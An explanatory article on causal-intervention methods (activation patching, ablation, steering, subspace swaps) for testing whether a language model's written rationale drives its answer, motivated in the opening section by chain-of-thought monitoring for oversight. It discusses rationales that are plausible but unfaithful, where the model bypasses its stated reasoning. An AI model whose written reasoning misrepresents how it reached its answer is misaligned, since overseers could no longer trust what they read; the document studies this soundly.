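# Measuring by causal intervention how strongly a language model's stated rationale drives its answer

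## What it means for a stated rationale to drive an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. When asked a question that is at all difficult, it usually writes out some reasoning before it answers. Most papers call this reasoning a chain of thought, but a plainer word is rationale. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, gives an example in which a model was asked for 264 + 964. The model split 964 into 900 and 64, added 900 to 264 to get 1164, added 64, and answered 1228.

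The sum and every step are correct, but the written working would look the same whether or not the steps produced the answer. If they did, the final 1228 depends on the 1164 in the middle, and the model would have answered 1238 if that line had read 1174. But the network may equally have worked out 1228 from the question alone, in which case it would have given that answer under almost any working.

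Whether a rationale drives the answer has begun to matter for overseeing AI systems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, recommends that overseers read the rationales of AI systems for signs of intended misbehaviour. It also calls for better tests of whether the text causally affects what the system does. Nobody can settle that by inspecting the program, because a model learns its own strategies in training, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes these as "inscrutable" to its developers. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* described the science as far from settled. One way to make progress is to intervene by changing something inside the network as it processes the words of the rationale, letting it continue,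 and checking whether the answer changes.

### How one position in a text affects another

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates them one at a time. The network takes in the whole text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the network again. So when the model generates its final answer, 1228, its input includes both the question and the finished rationale.

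A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a running total, to which each layer adds the result of its own computation on the vector. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. A model with 40 layers therefore has 4,000 hidden states for a text of 100 tokens, and an experimenter can overwrite any of them.

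A layer (some papers say block) has two parts. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, reading from one token's vector and writing to another's. In models of this kind, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, using the vectors that the layer below produced. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that information can therefore take at most as many steps in a single run as the network has layers.

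Once the text of the rationale is fixed, it can affect the answer only through attention, which gives the experimenter a definite place to intervene. While the model is still writing, each token it chooses is also fed back in as input to the first layer. Korbak and colleagues note that this is the only way a result from a late layer can reach an earlier one. This is why writing out a result can help. Once the model has written 1164, that number is available from the first layer, and the full depth of the network can work on it.

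A proof by He and colleagues shows that on certain tasks with many steps that build on one another, if the problem is long enough, no amount or kind of training lets a transformer (the type of network in question) keep its accuracy when filler replaces its rationale. On the hardest of these tasks, accuracy drops to chance. Adding two three-digit numbers isn't such a task, and nothing in the network's design forces the model to reach its answer through 1164.

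### The causal graph

A question can influence a model's answer in two ways. It can shape the rationale, which then shapes the answer, or it can affect the answer directly, because the model can attend to the question as well as the rationale when it produces the answer. If all the influence on the answer comes directly from the question, the model has bypassed its rationale.

Agreement between the working and the answer is weak evidence that the working drives the answer, since the model derives both from the same question. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses a fixed rule to compute which decision the model's own intermediate structure implies. The first score is the share of cases in which the model's decision matches the implied one. The second score counts only cases in which the two match both before and after someone alters the structure. The drop from the first score to the second is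 the share of cases in which the model reached the matching decision from the question without relying on the structure.

For the size of each influence the standard definitions come from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that goes back to 2001 and has drug trials and hiring discrimination in view. They carry over easily. Take two questions, q₀ and q₁, and the rationales r₀ and r₁ that the model writes for them. Settle on one particular answer, and let P(q, r) stand for the probability that the model gives that answer when it has question q and rationale r in front of it. Then, averaging over many such pairs:

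- total effect = P(q₁, r₁) − P(q₀, r₀)
- direct effect = P(q₁, r₀) − P(q₀, r₀)
- mediated effect = P(q₀, r₁) − P(q₀, r₀)

The direct effect comes from changing the question while leaving the old rationale in place. For the mediated effect the question stays as it was, and the experimenter pastes in the rationale that the model would have written for the other one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use exactly these formulas with q₁ as the original question plus a hint, for instance a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. (Most papers say "indirect" where "mediated" stands here. The sign can differ too: Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, subtract the changed case from the original, so that a positive number means a loss of accuracy.)

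As an invented example, let q₀ be 264 + 964 and q₁ be 264 + 974, and consider the probability that the model answers 1238.

| Probability of answering 1238 | Rationale for 264 + 964 | Rationale for 264 + 974 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 264 + 964 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Question 264 + 974 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

The total effect is 0.96 − 0.02 = 0.94. The direct effect is 0.08 and the mediated effect is 0.68, so this hypothetical model's answer depends heavily on its rationale. These two effects add up to 0.76, which is 0.18 less than the total effect.

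The direct effect (0.08) and the mediated effect (0.68) need not add up to the total effect (0.94). Pearl shows that they are sure to do so when the system is linear, and neural networks are not. The total effect does always equal the mediated effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from q₁ back to q₀ with r₁ in place. In the table the reverse change is 0.70 − 0.96 = −0.26, and 0.68 + 0.26 = 0.94. Changing the question from q₀ to q₁ therefore adds 0.08 with r₀ in place and 0.26 with r₁ in place. The share of the effect that passes through the rationale depends on how it is defined. It is 72 per cent if we divide 0.68 by 0.94, and 91 per cent if we count everything except the direct 0.08 as mediated.

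The direct and mediated effects can both be zero even when the total effect is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, because the drug causes headaches, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Giving the drug while keeping aspirin at zero does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the mediated effect is zero too, yet the patient gets better when taking the drug in the ordinary way. Similarly, a model that used a rationale only when it fitted the question would have a mediated effect of zero, even though it could not get the answer without the rationale.

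In one respect, these effects are easier to measure in language models than in patients. Pearl's difficulty was that the effects compare what the same person would do treated and untreated, and a trial can rarely test one person both ways. A model can be run on the same question any number of times, from an identical starting point, with any rationale in place. The hybrid P(q₀, r₁), which takes a set of assumptions to estimate in medicine, can therefore be measured here with another run.

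### Plausible, decodable, influential, faithful

A rationale is plausible if it reads like a sensible way to reach the answer. It is decodable if a trained classifier, called a probe, can recover its content from the model's hidden states, whether or not the model uses that content. It is influential if changing it changes the answer, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached the answer. People often infer each of these properties from the one before it, but any of those inferences can fail.

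Suppose a model explains 264 + 964 in the schoolbook way, column by column with a carried one. The explanation is plausible, but the model may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a kind of helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating the helices of the two numbers to produce the helix of the sum. The interpretability company Goodfire describes an addition module that doesn't use columns either. For 6 + 8, it computes several remainders of the sum in parallel, including 0 on division by 2, 4 on division by 5 and 4 on division by 10, which together identify the sum. Such a method doesn't need to represent a carried one, so a probe that looked for one at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, might well find nothing. The explanation would then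 be plausible but not decodable. Once the model has written "carry the one", a probe can easily find those words at their own positions, but this reveals little about how the model added.

Content that a probe can decode may have no influence on the answer. According to Elhage and colleagues, whatever a layer adds to the running vector stays there until a later layer removes it. The number 1164 could therefore remain in the vector at the position where the model produces the answer, and a probe would find it there even if no later layer used it. In that case, overwriting the number would leave the answer at 1228.

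The gap between influence and faithfulness is the most important one for anyone who wants to trust a rationale. Rationales tend to end by stating the answer. If a model merely copied that last line, changing the line would change the answer, so the mediated effect would be large even though the working above it had no effect. Paul and colleagues saw something close to this in models fine-tuned on reference rationales for multiple-choice questions. The rationales often contained the answer, and the models learned to copy it.

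Zaman and Srivastava distinguish an unfaithful rationale from an incomplete one. They argue that because the computation is spread across the whole network, any account of it in sentences must leave things out, but what the account does include can still be true. Lanham and colleagues allow that a rationale might be faithful even if it comes after the answer is already settled. That makes sense if the rationale is a report on a finished calculation. But most readers take the rationale to be the calculation itself, and in that stricter sense a faithful rationale must at least have influenced the answer.

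### From editing the text to changing the hidden states

Experiments can test influence more directly than the other three properties, and the easiest experiment is to edit the rationale's words. This requires no access to the network's internals, so it works even on a model available only as an online service. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 with a model of 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut rationales short, inserted mistakes, reworded them or replaced them with rows of dots. Cutting the rationale short changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems.

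In 2024, Paul and colleagues tested twelve models using an explicit causal graph. They gave the models a question with the rationale for an altered version of it, and GPT-4 changed its answer only 30 per cent of the time.

On the mathematical problems, Paul and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often treated the planted steps as wrong and went on to write correct ones. The steps must have affected the model for it to reject them, so the low score in those cases reflects a rationale that GPT-4 processed and rejected. The score alone can't show that GPT-4 mostly ignored its rationale, because a rejected rationale and an ignored one can both produce a low score.

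Tests that cut part of a rationale are hard to interpret because, as He and colleagues found, accuracy after a cut depends on how often the remaining text already states the answer. When they erased the whole rationale, the accuracy of open reasoning models fell by 52 to 82 percentage points on MATH-500 and AIME, two collections of hard mathematics problems, so the text matters there. Shuffling its sentences did no harm, but shuffling its tokens did as much damage as erasing it. The token-shuffled text may have lacked the information, or the models may have been unable to read it in that form. He and colleagues raise this as a general difficulty with such tests, since a drop in accuracy may come from the rationale or from the part of the model that reads it. Lanham and colleagues and Paul and colleagues also concede that their methods don't reveal the model's internal process.

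Editing a word in the rationale can change the hidden states in every layer, both at that word's position and at every later one, so the experiment measures the combined effect across all layers. A researcher who instead leaves the words alone and overwrites the hidden states at their positions, say after layer 20, disturbs much less. Later positions keep the information they received from the original rationale in the first 20 layers, and only layers 21 and above receive the altered states.

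By repeating this at each layer, the researcher can find where in the network the answer depends on the rationale. Suppose the answer changes to 1238 when states for 1174 replace the states for 1164 at any layer up to the 15th, but stays the same when the replacement is made at the 16th or later. Then later positions picked up the number around layer 16 and did not use the original states after that. Editing the text could not reveal this. A researcher who tested only layer 20 would have seen no effect and might have wrongly concluded that the rationale did not influence the answer.

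Several procedures can make such a replacement, and they differ in what they disturb. A complication that the three boxes don't show affects all of them. The hidden state at a word of the rationale contains information about more than that word, because attention brings in information from earlier positions, including those of the question. If the new states for 1174 come from a run on 264 + 974, they may also contain information about the 974. Some of the rationale's apparent influence would then come from the other question.

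## Ways to intervene on the hidden states of a rationale

The usual way to change a rationale's hidden states in one run of a model (the recipient run) is to replace them with states copied from another run of the same model (the donor run). Most papers call this activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for it, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation.

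### The patching algorithm

To patch a rationale at some layer ℓ, an experimenter takes these steps:

1. Choose two problems with the same layout and different answers, and have the model write a rationale for each.
2. Run the model on the donor problem and its rationale, and store the hidden state at each position of the rationale after layer ℓ.
3. Run the model on the recipient problem and its rationale, and note the answer.
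4. Run the recipient again as far as layer ℓ. At each position of the rationale, replace its hidden state with the donor's state from the same position.
5. Let the later layers compute as usual.
6. Read the new answer.
7. Repeat for other layers and for many other pairs of problems.

Step 4 replaces the recipient's hidden state h with the donor's hidden state g (h ← g) at every position in the rationale and does not intervene at other positions. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) apply this procedure to small models that write a rationale and then a one-token claim.

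A pair of addition problems from Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, shows how it works.

| | Donor run | Recipient run |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A=1+B, B=2+4; A=? | A=2+B, B=1+3; A=? |
| Rationale: repeat the equations | A=1+B, B=2+4 | A=2+B, B=1+3 |
| Rationale: work out B | B=6 | B=4 |
| Rationale: put B into the equation for A | A=1+B, A=1+6 | A=2+B, A=2+4 |
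| Answer | A=7 | A=6 |

Suppose the experimenter patches the whole rationale after layer 10. The recipient's input still contains "A=2+4", but from layer 11 onwards, any position that attends to those words receives information from the states for "A=1+6". If the answer changes to 7, the later layers used the states of the rationale. If it stays at 6, the model may have bypassed the rationale, or the first ten layers may already have passed the number on to later positions. Patching the rationale after the last layer can't change the answer in any model, because no attention layers remain to carry the new states to the answer.

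A third answer is possible too. Suppose the experimenter replaces only the states for "B=4" with those for "B=6". If the later layers add this 6 to the recipient's own 2, the model will answer 8. Kudo and colleagues count a success only when the answer becomes the donor's, so they would score the 8 as a failure, even though the rationale plainly affected the answer. It is therefore worth recording every answer, and not just whether it matched the donor's. (Third answers do occur: one of Ananthula and Kumarappan's models gave one in a single run out of 64.)

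### Choosing the donor

A patch can only reveal the effect of something that differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A donor run on "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while one on the same sentence in Italian shows where it handles the language. In the addition example, both rationales use addition, so the patch tests the influence of the numbers. If the rationale mainly affected the answer by leading the model to add rather than subtract, the patch would miss that effect.

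In the example, the two questions differ as well as the two rationales, so the donor's states also carry some information about the donor's question. Kudo and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out. One remedy is to choose problems that differ as little as possible. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a model that reasons in a short series of vectors instead of words. For one test, they used donors that had the same last input as the recipient but a different intermediate result. Another remedy is to produce the donor states by running the other problem's rationale after the recipient's own question. This removes the donor's question, but the rationale then contradicts the question it follows, and the model may treat it as a mistake, as GPT-4 did with the steps that Paul and colleagues planted.

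The donor run can also be one without a rationale. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) copy states from such a run into the rationale positions of a run that has one, and measure how much the probability of a reference answer falls. Because this donor supports no rival answer, the experiment can show only a loss of probability. That loss may come from removing the rationale's content or just from disturbing the network, so they compare it with the effect of control patches at other positions.

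Random noise is the crudest donor. It needs no second problem, but it can create states unlike any that occur in ordinary use. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found evidence of this in a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name. Certain attention heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on that name. Adding noise to the input vector of a key word reduced this to 0.26, with 0.21 on the wrong name, so the noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in a similar word of the same length wherever possible. Noise is more useful as a comparison, because if it does as much damage as a real donor, the content of the donor's states doesn't explain the damage.

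### Breaking a working run or restoring a broken one

An experimenter can test whether the original states were necessary by putting bad states into a run that gives the right answer and seeing whether the answer becomes wrong. Putting good states into a run that gives the wrong answer tests whether they are sufficient to correct it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising, and stress that they are not symmetric. Suppose the model can get its answer by two routes, one from the question and one from the rationale. Either route may be enough by itself, or the model may need both.

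| | Break only the rationale in a working run | Restore only the rationale in a run where both routes are broken |
|---|---|---|
| Either route is enough | Answer survives | Answer returns |
| Both routes are needed | Answer is lost | Answer stays wrong |

A test of necessity therefore misses a rationale that the model uses but could do without, and a test of sufficiency misses one that works only together with the question. On easy sums, the model may well be able to answer with or without the rationale, so if breaking the rationale has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

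The patch between two addition problems tests both necessity and sufficiency. Any answer other than 6 shows that something in the recipient's original states was necessary to produce 6. An answer of 7 also shows that the donor's states are sufficient to produce 7, even when the question calls for 6.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, test only sufficiency. They run a model on a school arithmetic problem with a rationale and take the hidden state of one rationale token. They then run the model on the same problem with a prompt that forbids written steps, and patch that state into the last position. They call a problem recoverable if any single patch leads to the right answer. This standard is lenient because they try every token of the rationale at about half the layers, so a rationale of 100 tokens in a 32-layer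 model gives about 1,600 chances. About a fifth of the successful patches still worked when they substituted random vectors of the same size. A success also doesn't show whether the original run used that state, since the model could have stored the solution there and taken its answer from somewhere else.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) copy the outputs of individual attention heads from a run with a rationale into the answer position of a run without one. They also switch the same heads off in a separate experiment, because copying can't show that the heads are necessary.

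### Positions, layers and text

Patching the position where the model produces its answer does not isolate the rationale's influence, because everything else that influences the answer passes through that position too. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the vector at that position alone, so a patch there always produces the donor's answer, whether or not the donor used its rationale. In the addition example, the model answers at the final "=", so the experimenter must leave that token out of the patch. Replacing the vectors at every position after a given layer is equally uninformative, because the rest of the computation is then the donor's.

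Even so, comparing patches at different positions can help trace how information reaches the answer. When Liang and Pan corrupted the last input of a problem, patching the reasoning vectors repaired no cases, while patching the answer position after the second of three layers repaired all of them. That input evidently reached the answer without passing through the reasoning. Sometimes the information is too spread out for such a comparison. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) reports on a model whose verdicts on syllogisms changed when it received a learned prefix. Copying in states from a run without the prefix had almost no effect at the syllogism or at the answer position, but copying them in across the whole prompt undid most of the change.

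The number of layers patched also matters. After a patch at one layer, the rationale positions still attend to the recipient's question, so their states can drift back towards the recipient's. Patching several consecutive layers keeps them at the donor's values for longer. Kudo and colleagues replace one equation at a time across four layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared single-layer and multi-layer patching on feed-forward outputs, and found that the peak effect of patching neighbouring layers together was typically at least 20 per cent larger than the sum of their separate effects. The effect of patching a group of layers therefore can't be divided among the individual layers. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first.

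The experimenter must also decide whether to fix the text that follows the patch or let the model generate it. Kudo and colleagues keep the recipient's rationale fixed word for word and let the model generate only the token under test, so any change has to travel through the hidden states. They contrast this with an experiment by Kyle Cox, in which the model freely writes its rationale after its states at the end of the question are changed. That experiment tests whether the question's states shape the rationale, a different link in the causal graph.

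Mehrafarin and colleagues also let the model write freely after the patch. Some patches, especially those from verbs and names, led it to write out a complete new solution. The right answer may then have come from this new rationale. If so, the patched state did not need to contain the solution, only to get the model to start reasoning despite the instruction not to.

### When the positions do not line up

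Copying a state from position 7 of one text to position 7 of another makes sense only if the two positions play the same role. If the donor's rationale says "B=12" where the recipient's says "B=4", and each digit is a separate token, the extra digit shifts the donor's later tokens by one position relative to the recipient's.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
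| Recipient | B | = | 4 | , | A | = | 2 |
| Donor | B | = | 1 | 2 | , | A | = |

From position 4 onwards, every state lands one place too late, so the comma receives the state of a digit and the digit 2 receives the state of an equals sign. Scrambling the rationale this way will probably lower the probability of the original answer, so an experimenter who measures that drop will overestimate the rationale's influence. The model is also unlikely to produce the donor's answer, which makes the follow rate too low.

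The safest remedy is to use only texts of equal length. Kudo and colleagues build all problems of one type from a single template with one-digit numbers. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models handle drug names, keeps only sets of prompts in which the names match in token count and so do the whole prompts. Even then, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that one position can have different meanings in different examples. For instance, two rationales of equal length might take their steps in a different order.

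If the two texts must differ in length, the experimenter needs a rule for matching positions. When one text is the other with m extra tokens in front, position i in the shorter text corresponds to position i + m in the longer one, which is the rule in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*. Dura and colleagues put the result after "The answer is" in both runs so that they can find the answer position in each. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses the section headings of a fixed prompt format as markers. If a section runs from a to b in one prompt and from a′ to b′ in the other, position p goes to a′ + (p − a)(b′ − a′)/(b − a), rounded to a whole number. This puts a state in the right section but not necessarily on the right word, so it may be precise enough for a phrase but not for a digit.

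The problem is worse when the donor has no rationale, because it then has no positions that match the rationale's. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues copy states from "the same layer and token indices". For one set of yes-or-no questions, their longer prompts have supporting facts and reasoning between the question and the answer, while the shorter ones go straight from the question to the words "Final answer". The text just after the question in the long prompt therefore lines up with "Final answer" in the short one, and much of the remaining text may line up with nothing. An effect measured this way combines the effect of removing the rationale with the effect of inserting unrelated states.

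### Ablation

The remaining methods need no matching text, or change only part of a hidden state. The simplest overwrites the state h with a constant. Zero ablation sets h to 0, and mean ablation sets it to m, the average state over many texts.

Both methods assume that the constant represents an absence of information. Heimersheim and Nanda object that zero is not a special value for the network, and consider the mean only slightly more principled. A hidden state also encodes information other than the reasoning being tested, such as the language of the text and the identity of the word. Zeroing the state removes this information too, so it may disrupt the answer even if the answer does not depend on the reasoning. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such experiments, warns that zero ablation creates abnormal states by construction.

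Zeroing hidden states tends to overstate the rationale's importance. When Dura and colleagues zeroed randomly chosen heads, the accuracy of a small model with a rationale fell from 66 to 38 per cent. Zeroing the heads they had selected reduced accuracy far more, but without the random comparison, a reader would have attributed the whole drop to those heads. Mean ablation disrupts the model less and can understate the rationale's importance. For example, if every text in the average is a worked addition, the mean still contains the information that the task is addition.

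### Removing or adding a direction

An experimenter may want to change one property of a hidden state h and keep the rest. If the model represents that property along a single direction d (a vector of length 1), the experimenter can remove it by setting h ← h − (d·h)d, where d·h measures how far h extends along d. Setting h ← h + αd adds the property with strength α, an operation usually called steering. To find d, the experimenter can subtract the average state of one group of rationales from that of another, or use the weights of a probe.

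These interventions rely on the assumption that one direction captures the property and little else. If the model also stores the property elsewhere, removing d leaves the answer unchanged and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the property didn't matter. Adding a direction can lead the experimenter to conclude that the property mattered when it didn't. With a large enough α, almost any direction will change the answer, because the state ends up far from anything the model normally produces. A successful steering experiment therefore shows that adding the direction can change the answer, but not that the rationale was influencing the answer before the intervention.

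A safer variant takes the size of the change from a donor run. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, train a probe to recognise whether an option in a multiple-choice question is correct, then replace only the part of the state along the probe's direction with the donor's. The edit is h ← h + (d·g − d·h)d, where h is the original state, g is the donor's state and d is the probe's direction, scaled to unit length. The new value along d occurs in a real run, so there is no α to set too high. However, the direction still comes from a probe, which finds information that can be decoded from the state, and the model may not use that information.

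### Ablating features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It gives h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e, where b is a constant vector, each dₖ is a direction in the dictionary, fₖ is its strength in this state (zero for most k), and e is the remainder. Researchers call these directions features and label them by reading the texts in which they are strong. They ablate feature k by setting h ← h − fₖdₖ. They can also add a feature from another run. According to Mehrafarin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues moved features from runs with a rationale into runs without one.

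This method doesn't require the experimenter to guess which direction matters, but it assumes that the dictionary divides the state the way the model does. If the dictionary spreads "carry the one" over five features, ablating one of them may do nothing. Some of the content may also sit in e, which the ablation doesn't touch. In both cases the experimenter misses a real effect. If a feature has the wrong label, the experimenter sees a real change in the answer but attributes it to the wrong step of the rationale.

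### Blocking attention

An experimenter can also leave the states unchanged and stop other positions from attending to them. In each attention head, position i gives position j a score sᵢⱼ, and the share of its attention that goes to j is exp(sᵢⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(sᵢₖ) over all positions k that it can attend to. Setting sᵢⱼ to minus infinity for every j in the rationale makes those shares zero. Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to the reasoning vectors and the markers around them, and accuracy fell to 3.8 per cent. They then reopened one source at a time, and only the first four of the six vectors recovered most of the accuracy.

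The method assumes that the blocked route is the only one from the rationale to the answer. If the words "The answer is" stand between them, those words can attend to the rationale and pass its content on, so blocking only the answer position will understate the influence. The experimenter has to block attention to the rationale from every position after it. Blocking can also overstate the influence, because a head's attention weights must still add up to one. If the rationale had 0.6 of a head's attention and the question 0.4, the question now gets all of it, which may never have happened in training.

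One can instead block the answer's tokens from attending to the question, so that the question can affect the answer only through the rationale. Ananthula and Kumarappan describe a design of this kind for a model that comments on the board game Go. The tokens of the final claim can attend to the explanation but not to the board, so the claim has to depend on hidden states at the explanation's positions. It need not depend on the explanation's words, because those positions attended to the board earlier and their hidden states may carry facts about it that the explanation leaves out.

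### Learned subspace swaps

A model may represent a number, such as the value of B, along several directions, and the experimenter doesn't know beforehand which ones. Distributed alignment search finds them by training. The experimenter swaps only the part of the state that lies in a small subspace: h ← h + WWᵀ(g − h), where the columns of W are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The model stays fixed while an optimiser adjusts W until the swaps have the effect that a hypothesis predicts.

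In the addition example, the hypothesis might be that the subspace holds only the value of B. Swapping it should replace the recipient's 4 with the donor's 6 and leave the recipient's 2 unchanged, giving an answer of 8. An answer of 7 would mean that the swap had transferred more than B. The experimenter trains W on many such pairs and tests it on new ones. This method can support a much more specific claim than a patch of the whole state can.

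*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that when an optimiser searches for the direction to swap, it can find one that changes the answer even though the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce it. Suppose u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. The donor and recipient runs differ by 1 along u, but no later layer uses u. Later layers do use v, but the two runs have the same value along it, so neither direction normally carries the difference to the answer. If the optimiser picks the direction halfway between them, (u + v)/√2, the runs differ by 1/√2 along it. The swap then adds (1/√2) × (u + v)/√2, or ½u + ½v, to the recipient's state. This moves the state by ½ along v, which later layers use, so the answer may change.

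Patching the whole state at the same position is a simple check. It would change u by 1 and leave v unchanged, and the answer would stay the same. If patching a small part of a state changes the answer but patching all of it does not, the experimenter has reason to suspect that the subspace is an artefact of the search.

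## From a changed answer to an effect size

A patch produces a new set of probabilities for the answer. Several measures can reduce the change to one number, and the choice of measure can change which of two models appears to depend more on its rationale.

### One patch, seven scores

Take the addition example again. The recipient's question is A=2+B, B=1+3, with the answer 6, and the donor's answer is 7. Suppose an experimenter patches the whole rationale in two models, X and Y, and finds these (invented) probabilities:

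| Model and run | 6 | 7 | 8 | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, recipient before the patch | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| X, recipient after the patch | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| X, donor | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Y, recipient before the patch | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Y, recipient after the patch | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Y, donor | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If each model gives its most probable answer, the patch changes X's answer from 6 to 7 and Y's from 6 to 8.

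The follow rate is the share of pairs in which the patched model gives the answer that the donor's rationale supports. On this pair, X scores 1 and Y scores 0. The follow rate also misses any shift that doesn't change the top answer, even a large one. In one task in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the model chooses between two names and favours the right one by about 33 to 1 on average. A patch could cut that to 6 to 1, which is half the distance to even odds on a logarithmic scale, and the model would still choose the same name.

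The any-change rate counts every pair in which the answer differs after the patch, so X and Y both score 1. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) calls it the output change rate and also reports how often an originally correct answer stays correct after the patch. Neither figure shows whether the model used the donor's reasoning or was merely damaged by the patch. The answer also changes most easily when the model only slightly favored it before the patch.

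Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs in which the patched model gives the answer that a hypothesis about its method predicts. The hypothesis that the model adds the donor's B to the recipient's own 2 predicts 8, so Y scores 1 and X scores 0. Under the hypothesis that the model copies the rationale's conclusion, X scores 1 and Y scores 0.

This accuracy can reveal that a hypothesis about a network is wrong even when the network makes no mistakes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small logic network that is right on all four of its possible inputs but matches the hypothesis on only 26 of 32 swaps, or 81.25 per cent. But a model that ignores the patch will also score well if the hypothesis predicts no change for most pairs. The score also depends on how many units are swapped at once. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional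 Fidelity*, compared an image classifier with a simplified copy of it. The two agreed on 98 per cent of trials when each trial swapped about a tenth of the units, and on 56 per cent when it swapped about half.

The other scores use the probabilities themselves. The probability of the original answer, 6, drops by 0.50 in X and by 0.40 in Y. In Y it started at 0.50, so it could not have dropped by more than that. The starting point also affects how much a probability moves when the network's raw scores change. A network computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda found that, for the same reason, measuring probability can miss a component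 that works against the right answer. In their corrupted runs, that answer had a probability of only 0.03, which left little room for it to fall further.

The drop in log-probability measures proportional change. It is ln(0.90/0.40) = 0.81 for X and ln(0.50/0.10) = 1.61 for Y, so Y shows the larger effect by this measure. But a fall from 0.0010 to 0.0002 also gives 1.61, even though the model would rarely have given that answer in the first place. Once an answer is nearly certain, its log-probability barely changes, however much more confident the model becomes.

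Normalised logit recovery measures how far the patch moves the recipient towards the donor. Let D be the logit of 7 minus the logit of 6, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The score is

(D after the patch − D before the patch) / (D in the donor run − D before the patch).

In X, D rises from −3.11 to 0.12, and the donor's D is 3.11, so the score is 3.23/6.23 = 0.52. In Y, D rises from −0.92 to 1.10, and the donor's D is 0.92, so the score is 2.01/1.83 = 1.10. Y appears to have moved more than the whole way to 7, but it answers 8, which the score doesn't take into account. Y's score is also high because the gap between its two runs was small, since its confidence was low in both. Before the division, X's change in D is larger than Y's, at 3.23 compared with 2.01.

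When scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they warn that it also rises when a patch merely damages the model, since damage tends to lower whichever answer was ahead. For the normalised score, Wong and colleagues use the logit of the donor's answer alone, and Asiaee cuts off scores below 0 or above 1, which would hide Y's overshoot.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) propose a related score in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They edit the text instead of the hidden states, corrupting one step of a rationale and deleting everything after it. Their score is the percentage by which the right answer's lead over its closest rival shrinks. Gemma-2-9B scored −52.5 on a set of logic puzzles on which it was 99 per cent accurate, so corrupting the rationale increased the right answer's lead. To make models comparable, Ye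 and colleagues divide every lead by a constant for that model. But the constant cancels out when they calculate the percentage, so a model with small leads can still get large scores.

The last score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares whole distributions. It is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all answers, where p is an answer's probability before the patch and q its probability after it. X scores 0.58 and Y scores 0.54. The divergence registers a shift towards any answer, including 8, but does not show whether the shift was towards the donor's rationale. It also counts irrelevant changes, such as a new preference for writing "seven" instead of "7".

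| Score | X | Y | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the donor (answers 7) | 1 | 0 | X |
| Any change | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Interchange intervention accuracy, predicting 8 | 0 | 1 | Y |
| Drop in probability of 6 | 0.50 | 0.40 | X |
| Drop in log-probability of 6 | 0.81 | 1.61 | Y |
| Normalised logit recovery | 0.52 | 1.10 | Y |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.58 | 0.54 | X |

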